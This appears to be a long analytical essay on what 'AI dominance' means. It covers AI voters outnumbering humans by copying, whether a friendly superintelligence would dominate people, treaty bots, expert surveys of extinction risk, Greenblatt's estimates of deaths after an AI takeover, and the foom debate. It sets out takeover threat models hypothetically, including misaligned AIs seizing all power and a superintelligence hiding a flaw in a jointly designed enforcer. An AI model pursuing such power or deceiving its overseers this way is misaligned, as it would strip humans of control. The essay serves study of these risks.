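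AI could also come to dominate through democracy, if AI citizens voted beside humans and outnumbered them. Humans might then lose every vote even if elections were fair and courts were independent. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds made up an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

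In the remaining arrangement, an AI decides on people's behalf after polling them or modelling what they want. Suppose 52% of a country's voters want a new airport. One model predicts each voter's view with 90% accuracy, whichever side the voter is on. It estimates 51.6% support, so the airport is approved. A second model classifies every opponent correctly but misclassifies 5% of supporters as opponents. It is right about 97.4% of voters but estimates only 49.4% support, so the airport is rejected. The more accurate model produces the wrong decision because its errors all go one way, and nobody would know without holding a real vote.

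Modelling voters also skips the campaign, in which people hear arguments and may change their minds. And voters cannot remove a ruler that only predicts their votes. The arrangement would be much more democratic if, say, 1% of citizens could force a real referendum and the system had to accept the result.

### Voters who can copy themselves

"One person, one vote" works partly because it takes about two decades to produce a voter, but software can copy itself in far less time. In *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether democracy could survive if people could exist as software, and how much of it should survive.

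Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to one million AIs, and the number of AIs then doubles every month. The AIs start as about 1% of the electorate. There are 64 million of them after six months and 128 million after seven, so they overtake the human voters during the seventh month. After a year there are about 4.1 billion, or 41 for every human voter, and they would control the next election.

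Monthly doubling could not last long, because each copy needs hardware. But the AIs need only seven doublings for a majority, so they would have one in the seventh year even if their number doubled only once a year.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can make large numbers of minds loyal to a chosen cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control who may create such minds. Otherwise, election results would mostly depend on which side could afford more copies. High birth rates can also change an electorate, but parents can't decide how their children will vote.

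One remedy is to make copies share their creator's vote. If each of the million AIs had become 128, each copy would have 1/128 of a vote, and all the copies together would still have a million votes out of 101 million. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humans would probably change their constitutions in a similar way if they could duplicate themselves, so the rule need not be unfair to AI. The rule seems fair on the day of the copying, when all 128 agree about everything, but after twenty years they may have different jobs, friends and politics, and each will still have less than a hundredth of a vote.

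Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a copy. A party that wanted more votes could give each new mind a different taste in music but the same politics, and register it as a new person.

The state could limit reproduction instead. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely regulate this, perhaps through quotas or by requiring parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs. A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections, since a rich party could pay it. A quota would work better, but it would mostly delay the problem. If the population of a million AIs could grow by only 1% a year, it would match a constant human population of 100 million in about 463 years.

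Limits on reproduction restrict a liberty that most democracies take for granted, and they are hard to enforce because anyone with enough computing power could break them in private. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, partly by monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. But a government able to send an inspector into every computer could also use it to find opponents, which could make autocracy easier even though the limits are meant to protect democracy.

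A blunter remedy is to reserve a majority of votes for humans, however many AIs there are. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar claims of special privilege to justify oppressing other groups, and they ask whether this one would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle counts most strongly against excluding brain emulations, though minds very unlike ours might reasonably be treated differently.

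In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman add that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. For example, the state might limit the political power of illegally made copies to remove the incentive to make them. The drawback is that a copy would lose political power because of its maker's offence, which is like taking the vote away from people because their parents broke the law.

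Builders could also try to create AI voters who want to protect humans, which wouldn't require taking away anyone's vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives, support human rights, and design their successors to do the same. Humans might not need many resources to do well. In one of their examples, humans get 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find this at least 90% as desirable as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. The main difficulty is keeping the arrangement stable once digital minds outnumber humans.

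Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them politically obedient. Shulman and Bostrom think AI differs in two ways. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave in place. They might also be able to avoid creating a mind whose built-in loyalty conflicts with its deeper wishes.

These are good replies to the charge that such engineering wrongs the AIs, but they do little to answer the original worry about democracy, which was that somebody could manufacture voters with chosen opinions. This remedy does that. If the makers have settled how most of the electorate will vote on human rights, those rights are in effect a constitutional limit and the vote on them is a formality, though the limit might still be a good safeguard.

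*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's approach is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic concepts will not survive an intelligence explosion. Applied to elections, the objection might be that these remedies require counting minds, and there may be no correct count if minds can merge, split and share memories. This difficulty is real but perhaps not fatal, since companies also merge and split, and governments count them by keeping a register.

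### Whether a friendly ruler would still be a master

Suppose people solved these problems by handing government to one superintelligence that cared about them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would still be their master, because they would be free only at its pleasure. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out the argument in steps, which in condensed form are:

1. We should want to be free.
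2. We are not free if something has the capacity to interfere in our choices and we can't control how it uses that capacity.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence would have such a capacity.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

If this is right, even the best outcome many people hope for is bad. Luck compares the decision to build superintelligence to boarding a plane. We accept a small risk of a crash because the plane will probably arrive safely. But if even the best possible flight ended in a hijacking, we would refuse to board whatever the odds of a crash.

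The second step comes from Pettit's view that domination requires only an unchecked capacity to interfere. In his example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

Sparrow argues that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. By this standard, even a friendly AI that listened carefully to what people wanted, or modelled it, before acting would still dominate them if they couldn't make it comply.

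Allen's basketball coach has power over her players, but hardly anyone would call her their master. This is partly because the players consented, and partly because they can quit and the club can hire another coach. If they had signed contracts for life and nobody could ever dismiss her, their consent on the first day would mean little to a player who wanted to leave ten years later, and nothing to the players' children if they had to join the team too.

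Sparrow's argument survives this test, but it depends on the ruler's power more than on its intelligence. The coach may know far more about basketball than her players without dominating them, so superior intelligence isn't the problem by itself. A very intelligent AI that people could reliably switch off would be in much the same position as the coach. The argument applies to rulers whom nobody can remove, so it is mainly an objection to near-total power.

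Binding institutions might provide the missing control. Luck cites Arnold and Harris, who define power as arbitrary to the extent that effective rules and procedures don't reliably give the people subject to it control over how it is used. A superintelligence bound by such effective rules would not dominate anyone, but someone would have to enforce them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers could build AI systems, which they call "treaty bots", to enforce a treaty, constitution or law permanently. Parties that distrust each other might build a treaty bot together, in a form that both can understand. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design it and the more sophisticated one could inspect it. Both methods are difficult if the parties are humanity and a superintelligence. In a joint design, humans might miss a flaw that the superintelligence had hidden. If humans designed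 the bot alone, they might be unable to make it capable enough to restrain a superintelligence.

Even a successful enforcer could become a new master, unless it could only block the ruler's actions and never give orders. A permanent constitution would also bind later generations of voters, who might have good reasons to change it. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could permanently enforce tyranny as easily as minority rights.

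Bales allows that AI systems might also restrain one another through institutions of their own. If humans had no part in these institutions, they would still depend on the AI systems' goodwill, and so would not be free in Pettit's sense. They would probably be safer than under a single ruler, since several systems would have to turn against them at once.

Another proposed solution is to build a superintelligence that could never want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that something with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people couldn't want to torture a child for fun, but are still agents. Luck seems right. But a ruler that can't want to harm its subjects could still overrule them for their own good, and they would have no way to stop it.

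Luck's main reply is that the same argument would show we should not want God to exist, since God would be even more powerful than a superintelligence and just as impossible to overthrow. Anyone who wants God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck thinks that a loss of freedom need not be bad if the right kind of agent causes it. Such an agent would give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. Luck adds that Pettit himself once wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he favours.

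The comparison will persuade only people who would welcome God's existence. It also takes the ruler's goodness for granted. Luck uses an account of God in which perfect goodness follows from God's other attributes, but the goodness of a superintelligence would depend on engineers, who might have made a mistake that nobody could correct. Someone could therefore be happy to live under a perfectly good ruler and still refuse to build a ruler that people could not remove.

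### Forecasts of authoritarian government

Forecasters have considered the nearer question of whether AI will lead more human governments to become autocratic. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), including how many of the world's ten largest economies would be "authoritarian" on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index by 2040.

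The index covers 165 states and two territories. According to Our World in Data's *Democracy Index*, it scores each from 0 to 10 on elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties, then classifies it as a full democracy, flawed democracy, hybrid regime or authoritarian regime. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently classified as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

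| Assumption about AI | Median expert's forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|
| None | About two authoritarian states, as now |
| Rapid progress by 2030 | About a 25% chance of four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more |

Rapid progress here means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The forecast made without an assumption about the speed of progress covers both possibilities, so the rapid and slow worlds probably differ more than the two rows do.

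If the same ten countries were still the largest economies, a total of four would mean that two of the eight large democracies had become authoritarian. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression, and that it widens the range of possible political outcomes. The second argument could support a higher forecast even if AI didn't favour autocrats, because eight of the ten countries start outside the authoritarian class and greater uncertainty would therefore tend to raise the count.

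The recent trend in democracy is unclear. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that democracy scores stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, but leaves open whether this is a turning point or only a pause.

None of these figures measures how much power AI will hold. The index could class a country as authoritarian whether its president controlled the AI or merely signed what it produced. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) considers a case where humans are clearly in command. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, he puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The two most likely routes in his estimate are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. He says the number combines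 his gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, so it is best read as one informed person's opinion.

### Worlds with several kinds of rule

Vinding pointed out that a future dominated by AI could have democratic regions alongside autocratic ones, with different kinds of AI in power. Today's governments are also mixed. The Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies, the first time in twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

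Experts on international affairs don't expect one power to run the world soon. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 of them for the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Around nine in ten expected the world of 2036 to be divided between an American and a Chinese bloc or among several centres of power. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts who would have the most advanced AI by 2035 and how it would be governed, and they disagreed about almost everything.

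In a mixed world, there may be no single answer to whether AI rule is democratic, because the result depends on what we count. Suppose there are three regions. In the first, 500 million humans elect AI officials. In the second, a program rules 300 million humans by decree. In the third, 100 million humans vote alongside four billion brain emulations. Two of the three regions are democracies. A third of all humans live under the decrees, but only about 6% of all minds do. About 56% of humans (500 million of 900 million) live where human voters could win an election without help from AI voters.

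Such a mixture might not last while the regions could affect one another. A region that restricted copying to protect its human voters would have fewer workers and soldiers than a neighbour that allowed it. Bostrom and Shulman expect access to resources in space to matter even more, because a society that had it could quickly grow much larger than those without it and then easily coerce them. Regions that wanted to limit copying would therefore probably need a treaty that also bound their rivals.

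A mixture of democracies and autocracies could become permanent if civilisation spread so far through space that its regions lost contact. A democracy in one region would then be safe from an autocracy in another, but unable to help the people living under it.

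## How the definition changes estimates of probability

Two people who give very different odds that AI will dominate may expect the same future and be counting different parts of it. As an illustration, suppose that a forecaster divides the possibilities into five and gives each a probability:

| What happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Trained software seizes most of the power | 5% | 5% |
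| Trained software gains most of the power lawfully or by degrees | 15% | 20% |
| Brain emulations and enhanced humans hold most of the power | 10% | 30% |
| A small group of people rules through AI that it commands | 10% | 40% |
| Humans keep broad control | 60% | |

A forecaster might put the chance of AI dominance at 5% if only a seizure of power by software counts, and at 20% if the software may gain power by any route. Her estimate might rise to 30% if emulations and enhanced humans also count as AI, and to 40% if power exercised through AI counts too. She can hold all four estimates at once because each uses a different definition.

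Two people can also give the same number and disagree. Someone who puts 20% on a seizure and 0% on a lawful or gradual rise would match her 20% for trained software, but he thinks a seizure is four times as likely as she does. Two of her own estimates can also be equal even though they cover different outcomes. If emulations and enhanced people count as human, her chance of human disempowerment is 5% + 15% + 10%, or 30%. Her chance of AI dominance is also 30% if emulations and enhanced people count as AI, but the two estimates share outcomes that account for only 20 percentage points.

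### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In most surveys, respondents give one number and decide for themselves which outcomes it covers. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a 2025 journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

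For one question, all respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would someday exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad.

Each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about how likely something was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The possible cause was "future AI advances" in the general version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the loss-of-control version. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The means for these three questions come from an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024),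 which has the same title.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad overall impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

None of these questions specifies who ends up with the power. The forecaster in the illustration might include her 15% for a lawful or gradual rise if she thought it would leave humans severely disempowered, and exclude it if she expected them to live well. A permanent dictatorship run through obedient AI would disempower nearly everyone, but perhaps not "the human species", because the dictator is human.

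Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that nobody knows how much of the probability was for literal extinction. It cites several respondents' comments about other outcomes as some evidence that the share was low. It also says that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

### Why the narrower event looked more likely

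If humanity dies out because it can't control advanced AI, then advances in AI have presumably caused its extinction. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern.

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no respondent gave inconsistent answers. Much of the gap also seems to come from respondents choosing round numbers. The median was 5% for the general question, where 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and 10% for the loss-of-control question, where 51% did. A difference of four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double the median.

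Rounding isn't the whole explanation, because the means also differ, by 3.2 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. Random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

The wording therefore probably changed some answers. Mentioning a cause can make an outcome easier to imagine, and people tend to judge vivid stories more probable than the broader events that include them. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking what would happen *if* humans couldn't control AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that humans lose control, and a 50% chance that losing control would lead to extinction or disempowerment. Her answer to the question as written should be 10%, but if she read it as conditional, she would answer 50%. Since nobody answered both versions, the survey can't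 show which explanation is right.

AI Impacts concludes from the three versions together that the median for the general risk must be at least 5%, whichever version people saw, because anyone who gives 5% to the outcome within 100 years should give at least 5% to it ever happening. This follows if people's answers are consistent, but the loss-of-control result is a reason to doubt that they would be.

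A similar problem affected the survey's forecasts of when AI would match humans. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are almost 70 years apart.

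### The dispute over the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. The question about overall impact includes that assumption, but the other three don't, and their mean answers were higher. The overall question also made respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their answers.

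Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. This does make the answers hard to interpret, but the loss-of-control version, which came closest to specifying a mechanism, produced the least consistent result. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the choice of conferences, which left out those on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

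AI Impacts has good answers to the charge that worried people inflated its survey results. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

None of this shows that the answers are accurate. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how they were asked. The very low answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than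 5%.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed researchers on what one thing about AI worried them most. They analysed 4,260 responses, and only 3% of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named by around 10%.

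This is consistent with a median of 5%, because a researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question is better for learning what researchers worry about, but it can't show how probable they think any of it is. It did separate concerns that the 2023 questions had combined. "Alignment and control" was the main worry in 4% of answers and "disempowerment" in 1%.

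### Newer surveys

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 attendees who allowed their answers to be published gave estimates ranging from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

AI safety leaders at the summit and ordinary AI researchers answered different questions, so the fivefold gap between their estimates doesn't measure how much more the leaders worry about AI. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered plague could count. It also set a deadline, was asked more than two years later, and required disempowerment to be permanent but not necessarily "severe". And most people who go to such a summit have already decided that these risks are worth devoting their careers to.

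The respondents' comments show they were not all forecasting the same event. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if present-day humans were gone. A third excluded cases where humanity deliberately hands over to successors who keep many of its values. If AIs gained power lawfully in the way Barnett hopes, some of these respondents would say the event had happened and others would not.

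Questions about extinction alone tend to get lower answers. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general.

An added assumption can push answers the other way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reused the general question from 2023 at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this book, which probably explains much of the difference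 from the researchers' 5%, but the assumption also matters. Someone who thinks the risk is 60% without intervention and 10% with it, and expects intervention half the time, has an overall estimate of 35%.

*Catastrophe* can also mean something much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, consulted in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing much changed. Examples of such outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One of the 18 risks was the centralisation of power, but a loss of that size could happen without permanently changing who holds power.

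Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general version of the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median, but their mean was lower, at 10.2% against 16.2%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk doubts that the models reached this figure independently, since their training data probably included published polls of experts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk.

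### Estimates with different deadlines and conditions

Individual forecasts vary just as much in what they cover. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its opening summary says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

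*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives his figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought that condition had a 30% chance of being met, and that there was no danger otherwise, his overall figure would be 21%.

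Assuming that the risk is the same every year puts estimates with different deadlines on a common scale. A 10% risk over ten years is then about 1.05% a year, and a 5% risk over a hundred years is about 0.05% a year. As a raw percentage, Hubinger's figure is double the 2023 median for the hundred-year question, but on this scale it is at least twenty times as high, even though his event is narrower. The assumption is crude, because the danger would probably be greatest in the years when very capable systems first appeared, but the two numbers can't be compared without some assumption of this kind.

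A headline can describe a different event from the statement it reports. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano does not say in the quotation whether anyone would die. Soares, by contrast, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

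### Takeover and death

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die *if* misaligned AIs took over. He guesses that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He excludes power they gain by trading with humans, if they mostly keep their side of the deals, and outcomes in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of power. His percentages therefore apply to the forecaster's 5% for seizure in the illustration, and would give her a 1.25% chance of extinction by this route. They don't apply to her 15% for a lawful or gradual rise, except where the AIs cheated.

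Most of Greenblatt's extinction estimate comes from industrial expansion. AIs with complete control might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and humans would die as a side effect. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough to save them. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have such a wish, for its own sake or because someone would reward them for it. After allowing for cases where a slight wish isn't enough, he arrives at a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

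He adds smaller amounts for killing during the takeover and for AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, which brings the total to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to roughly half of all people.

A reader who accepted this structure gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care about humans even a little. Using that estimate in Greenblatt's calculation and changing nothing else lowers the chance that such a wish exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%, which makes extinction the most likely result of a takeover. The reader and Greenblatt could agree on the probability of a takeover and still report very different probabilities of extinction.

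Someone who agrees with Greenblatt can also sound far more alarmed than Hubinger. One AI safety researcher put the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction, slightly below Hubinger's figure. The chance of extinction within ten years would be lower, because Greenblatt's estimate includes extinction up to 300 years after takeover.

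Greenblatt also specifies what counts as death. He doesn't count uploading a person as a brain emulation if the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection, but he does if they would object on reflection. He also counts altering someone without informed consent so much that they become an extremely different person. He doesn't consider humanity extinct if its members freely chose to become something very inhuman.

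Suppose that after a takeover, 60% of people accept an offer to be uploaded, which destroys their bodies. AIs upload another 30% who would never accept, and the remaining 10% live on in their bodies. By Greenblatt's rule, 30% of people have died. Someone who thinks each of us is a biological organism would say 90% have died, and someone who thinks a person survives any accurate copying would say nobody has. If everyone had accepted the offer, Greenblatt would count no deaths, while someone with the biological view would call it extinction.

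### What a comparable question must specify

Fixing the definition of AI removes only part of the problem. Before comparing two forecasts, we also need to know:

- whether the event is a loss of power, a number of deaths or extinction, and whether uploading counts as death;
- who must hold the power afterwards, and whether lawful and gradual routes count;
- when the period starts and ends;
- what the forecaster had to assume, for instance that nobody regulates AI or that AGI already exists.

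The last item can hide another disagreement about definitions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. The February 2026 summit's definition required systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work. A forecast that begins "once we have AGI" could start years earlier under Field's definition.

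A question also needs an outcome that somebody can check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that claims of AI extinction aren't falsifiable. But a claim with a date can be, since anyone alive in 2036 will know that AI didn't kill everyone by then. Their survival wouldn't refute Hubinger's estimate, which was only a little over 10%. Nobody can observe that a loss of power is permanent, so a question about disempowerment could instead be whether humans have been unable to overrule AI for, say, twenty years.

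A usable version might be the probability that, by 2100, trained software that no person controls will have been able to overrule the governments of most of the world's people for twenty years, however it gained that ability. The forecaster in the illustration would start from her 5% and her 15%, then subtract the part of each in which she expects the software to gain this ability after 2080, too late to hold it for twenty years by 2100.

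## How the definition changes priorities

After specifying the outcome she gives 20%, a forecaster still has to decide what to do about it, and the most likely outcome may not be the one she can influence most. Most of Vinding's essay is about this choice. He argued that AI dominance does not imply fast development or concentration in one system, and that people who expect both still have other good options.

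### Fast and slow development

In 2022 Vinding thought a sudden change was quite unlikely, partly because of trends in computer hardware and economic growth. He added that it becomes more likely the more broadly we define AI dominance.

Vinding doubts that more is at stake when change comes fast, which might otherwise be a reason to give slow scenarios less attention. People fear that a fast takeoff would cause value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanently entrenched, but he points out that this could also happen in a slow-growth world. People trying to improve the outcome may also be more likely to succeed when growth is slow, and less likely to do harm by accident. For example, a policy institute might have a 2% chance of preventing a disaster in a fast takeoff and a 1% chance of causing one through haste. In a slower world, it might have the same chance of preventing a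 disaster but only a 0.2% chance of causing one. Its net contribution would then be 1.8 percentage points instead of 1, so if both worlds were equally likely and equally important, it would do nearly twice as much good by preparing for the slow one.

A better reason to favour the fast cases is that only people working now can help with them. If AI comes to dominate in 2150 rather than 2030, several generations will have had time to work on the problem, and they will know far more about it than anyone does today. This doesn't refute Vinding, who claimed only that a strong focus on fast growth isn't obviously right.

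### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Even very fast development might not put one system in charge. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve its own design, with each version building a better one, and quickly pull too far ahead of the rest of the world for anyone to catch up. People call this scenario "foom". Hanson expected machines to grow more capable together, as an economy does, because he thought progress comes mostly from many small innovations that developers sell and competitors copy.

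Hanson has suggested that this growth could be fast, with a machine economy doubling in size within weeks or months. Vinding says the debate is mainly about whether growth will be centralised or distributed, and he considers distributed growth considerably more likely.

Growth in AI capability shifts power between companies much more when only one of them grows than when they all do. Suppose a thousand companies each have 0.1% of the world's AI capability. If all of them become a thousand times more capable in a year, each still has 0.1%. If only one does, it ends the year with about half of the total.

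### Where effort has more influence

Someone who agrees with Hanson about what is likely could still decide to work on the concentrated case, because if one system ran everything, shaping it would affect everything. In a distributed world, the same effort would have to be spread across many systems.

Vinding replies that this strategy may require people to identify the system in advance, which they could easily get wrong. He also thinks that people can influence distributed worlds through formal institutions and widely shared values. These can affect a very large number of agents at once by shaping the norms and laws that govern how agents deal with one another.

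The comparison can be close. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of concentrated development and a 70% chance of distributed development. If development is concentrated, a team that works on one system has a 10% chance of picking the right one, in which case it determines the whole outcome. Its expected influence is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. If the team worked on institutions instead, it could determine 5% of the outcome under distributed development. Its expected influence would then be 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035, which is slightly higher.

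The table shows how far each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the single system became the better choice.

| Assumption | Starting value | The single system wins if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of concentrated development | 30% | Above 33.3% |
| Chance of picking the right system | 10% | Above 11.7% |
| Influence through institutions | 5% | Below 4.3% |
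| Importance of the concentrated case, relative to the distributed one | Equal | More than 16.7% greater |

Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a few percentage points, so the calculation can't settle the question. But it does show that believing distributed growth is more than twice as likely isn't enough to settle it.

Some of the assumptions also favour trying to pick the right system. A team that picked it would probably not control everything about it. If the team determined only half of the outcome, its expected influence would fall to 0.015. Good institutions might help in the concentrated case too, since laws bind the company that builds the system. If they gave the team even 1% influence in that case, the total for institutions would rise to 0.038.

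However, safety researchers may not have to pick a system, because they can publish a technique that any developer can use. This is the main weakness in Vinding's reply, although he said only that the strategy *may* require identifying the system. If there is a 40% chance that the leading developer adopts the technique, and adopting it determines half of the outcome, the expected influence is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.06. Picking is also easier when there are few candidates. If the winner were certain to be one of five known companies, a random guess would have a 20% chance of being right, compared with the 11.7% in the table.

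### What the evidence from 2026 changes

Vinding's doubts about rapid change look weaker now than they did in 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave the main reason as recursive self-improvement, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, and that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei says that today's AI can't yet build its successor without any human involvement but may be able to in the near future.

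The share of code that AI writes is less informative than it sounds. If researchers spent half their time writing code, and AI did 80% of that work without taking any of their time, they would save 40% of their time and work about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large gain but far short of an explosion. Amodei's direct statement that progress has sped up is better evidence, and he used it to argue for slowing down an industry that his own company helps lead.

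All this is evidence about how fast AI is gaining abilities, whereas Vinding was sceptical about a sudden change towards a world that AI dominates. An AI company can transform its research within a year while courts, armies and power stations carry on much as before. Someone who is now confident that AI's abilities will grow quickly therefore still needs an argument that power will shift to AI just as quickly. That is easiest to argue if software seizes power, because it wouldn't have to wait for institutions to hand anything over, and much harder if AI gains power lawfully.

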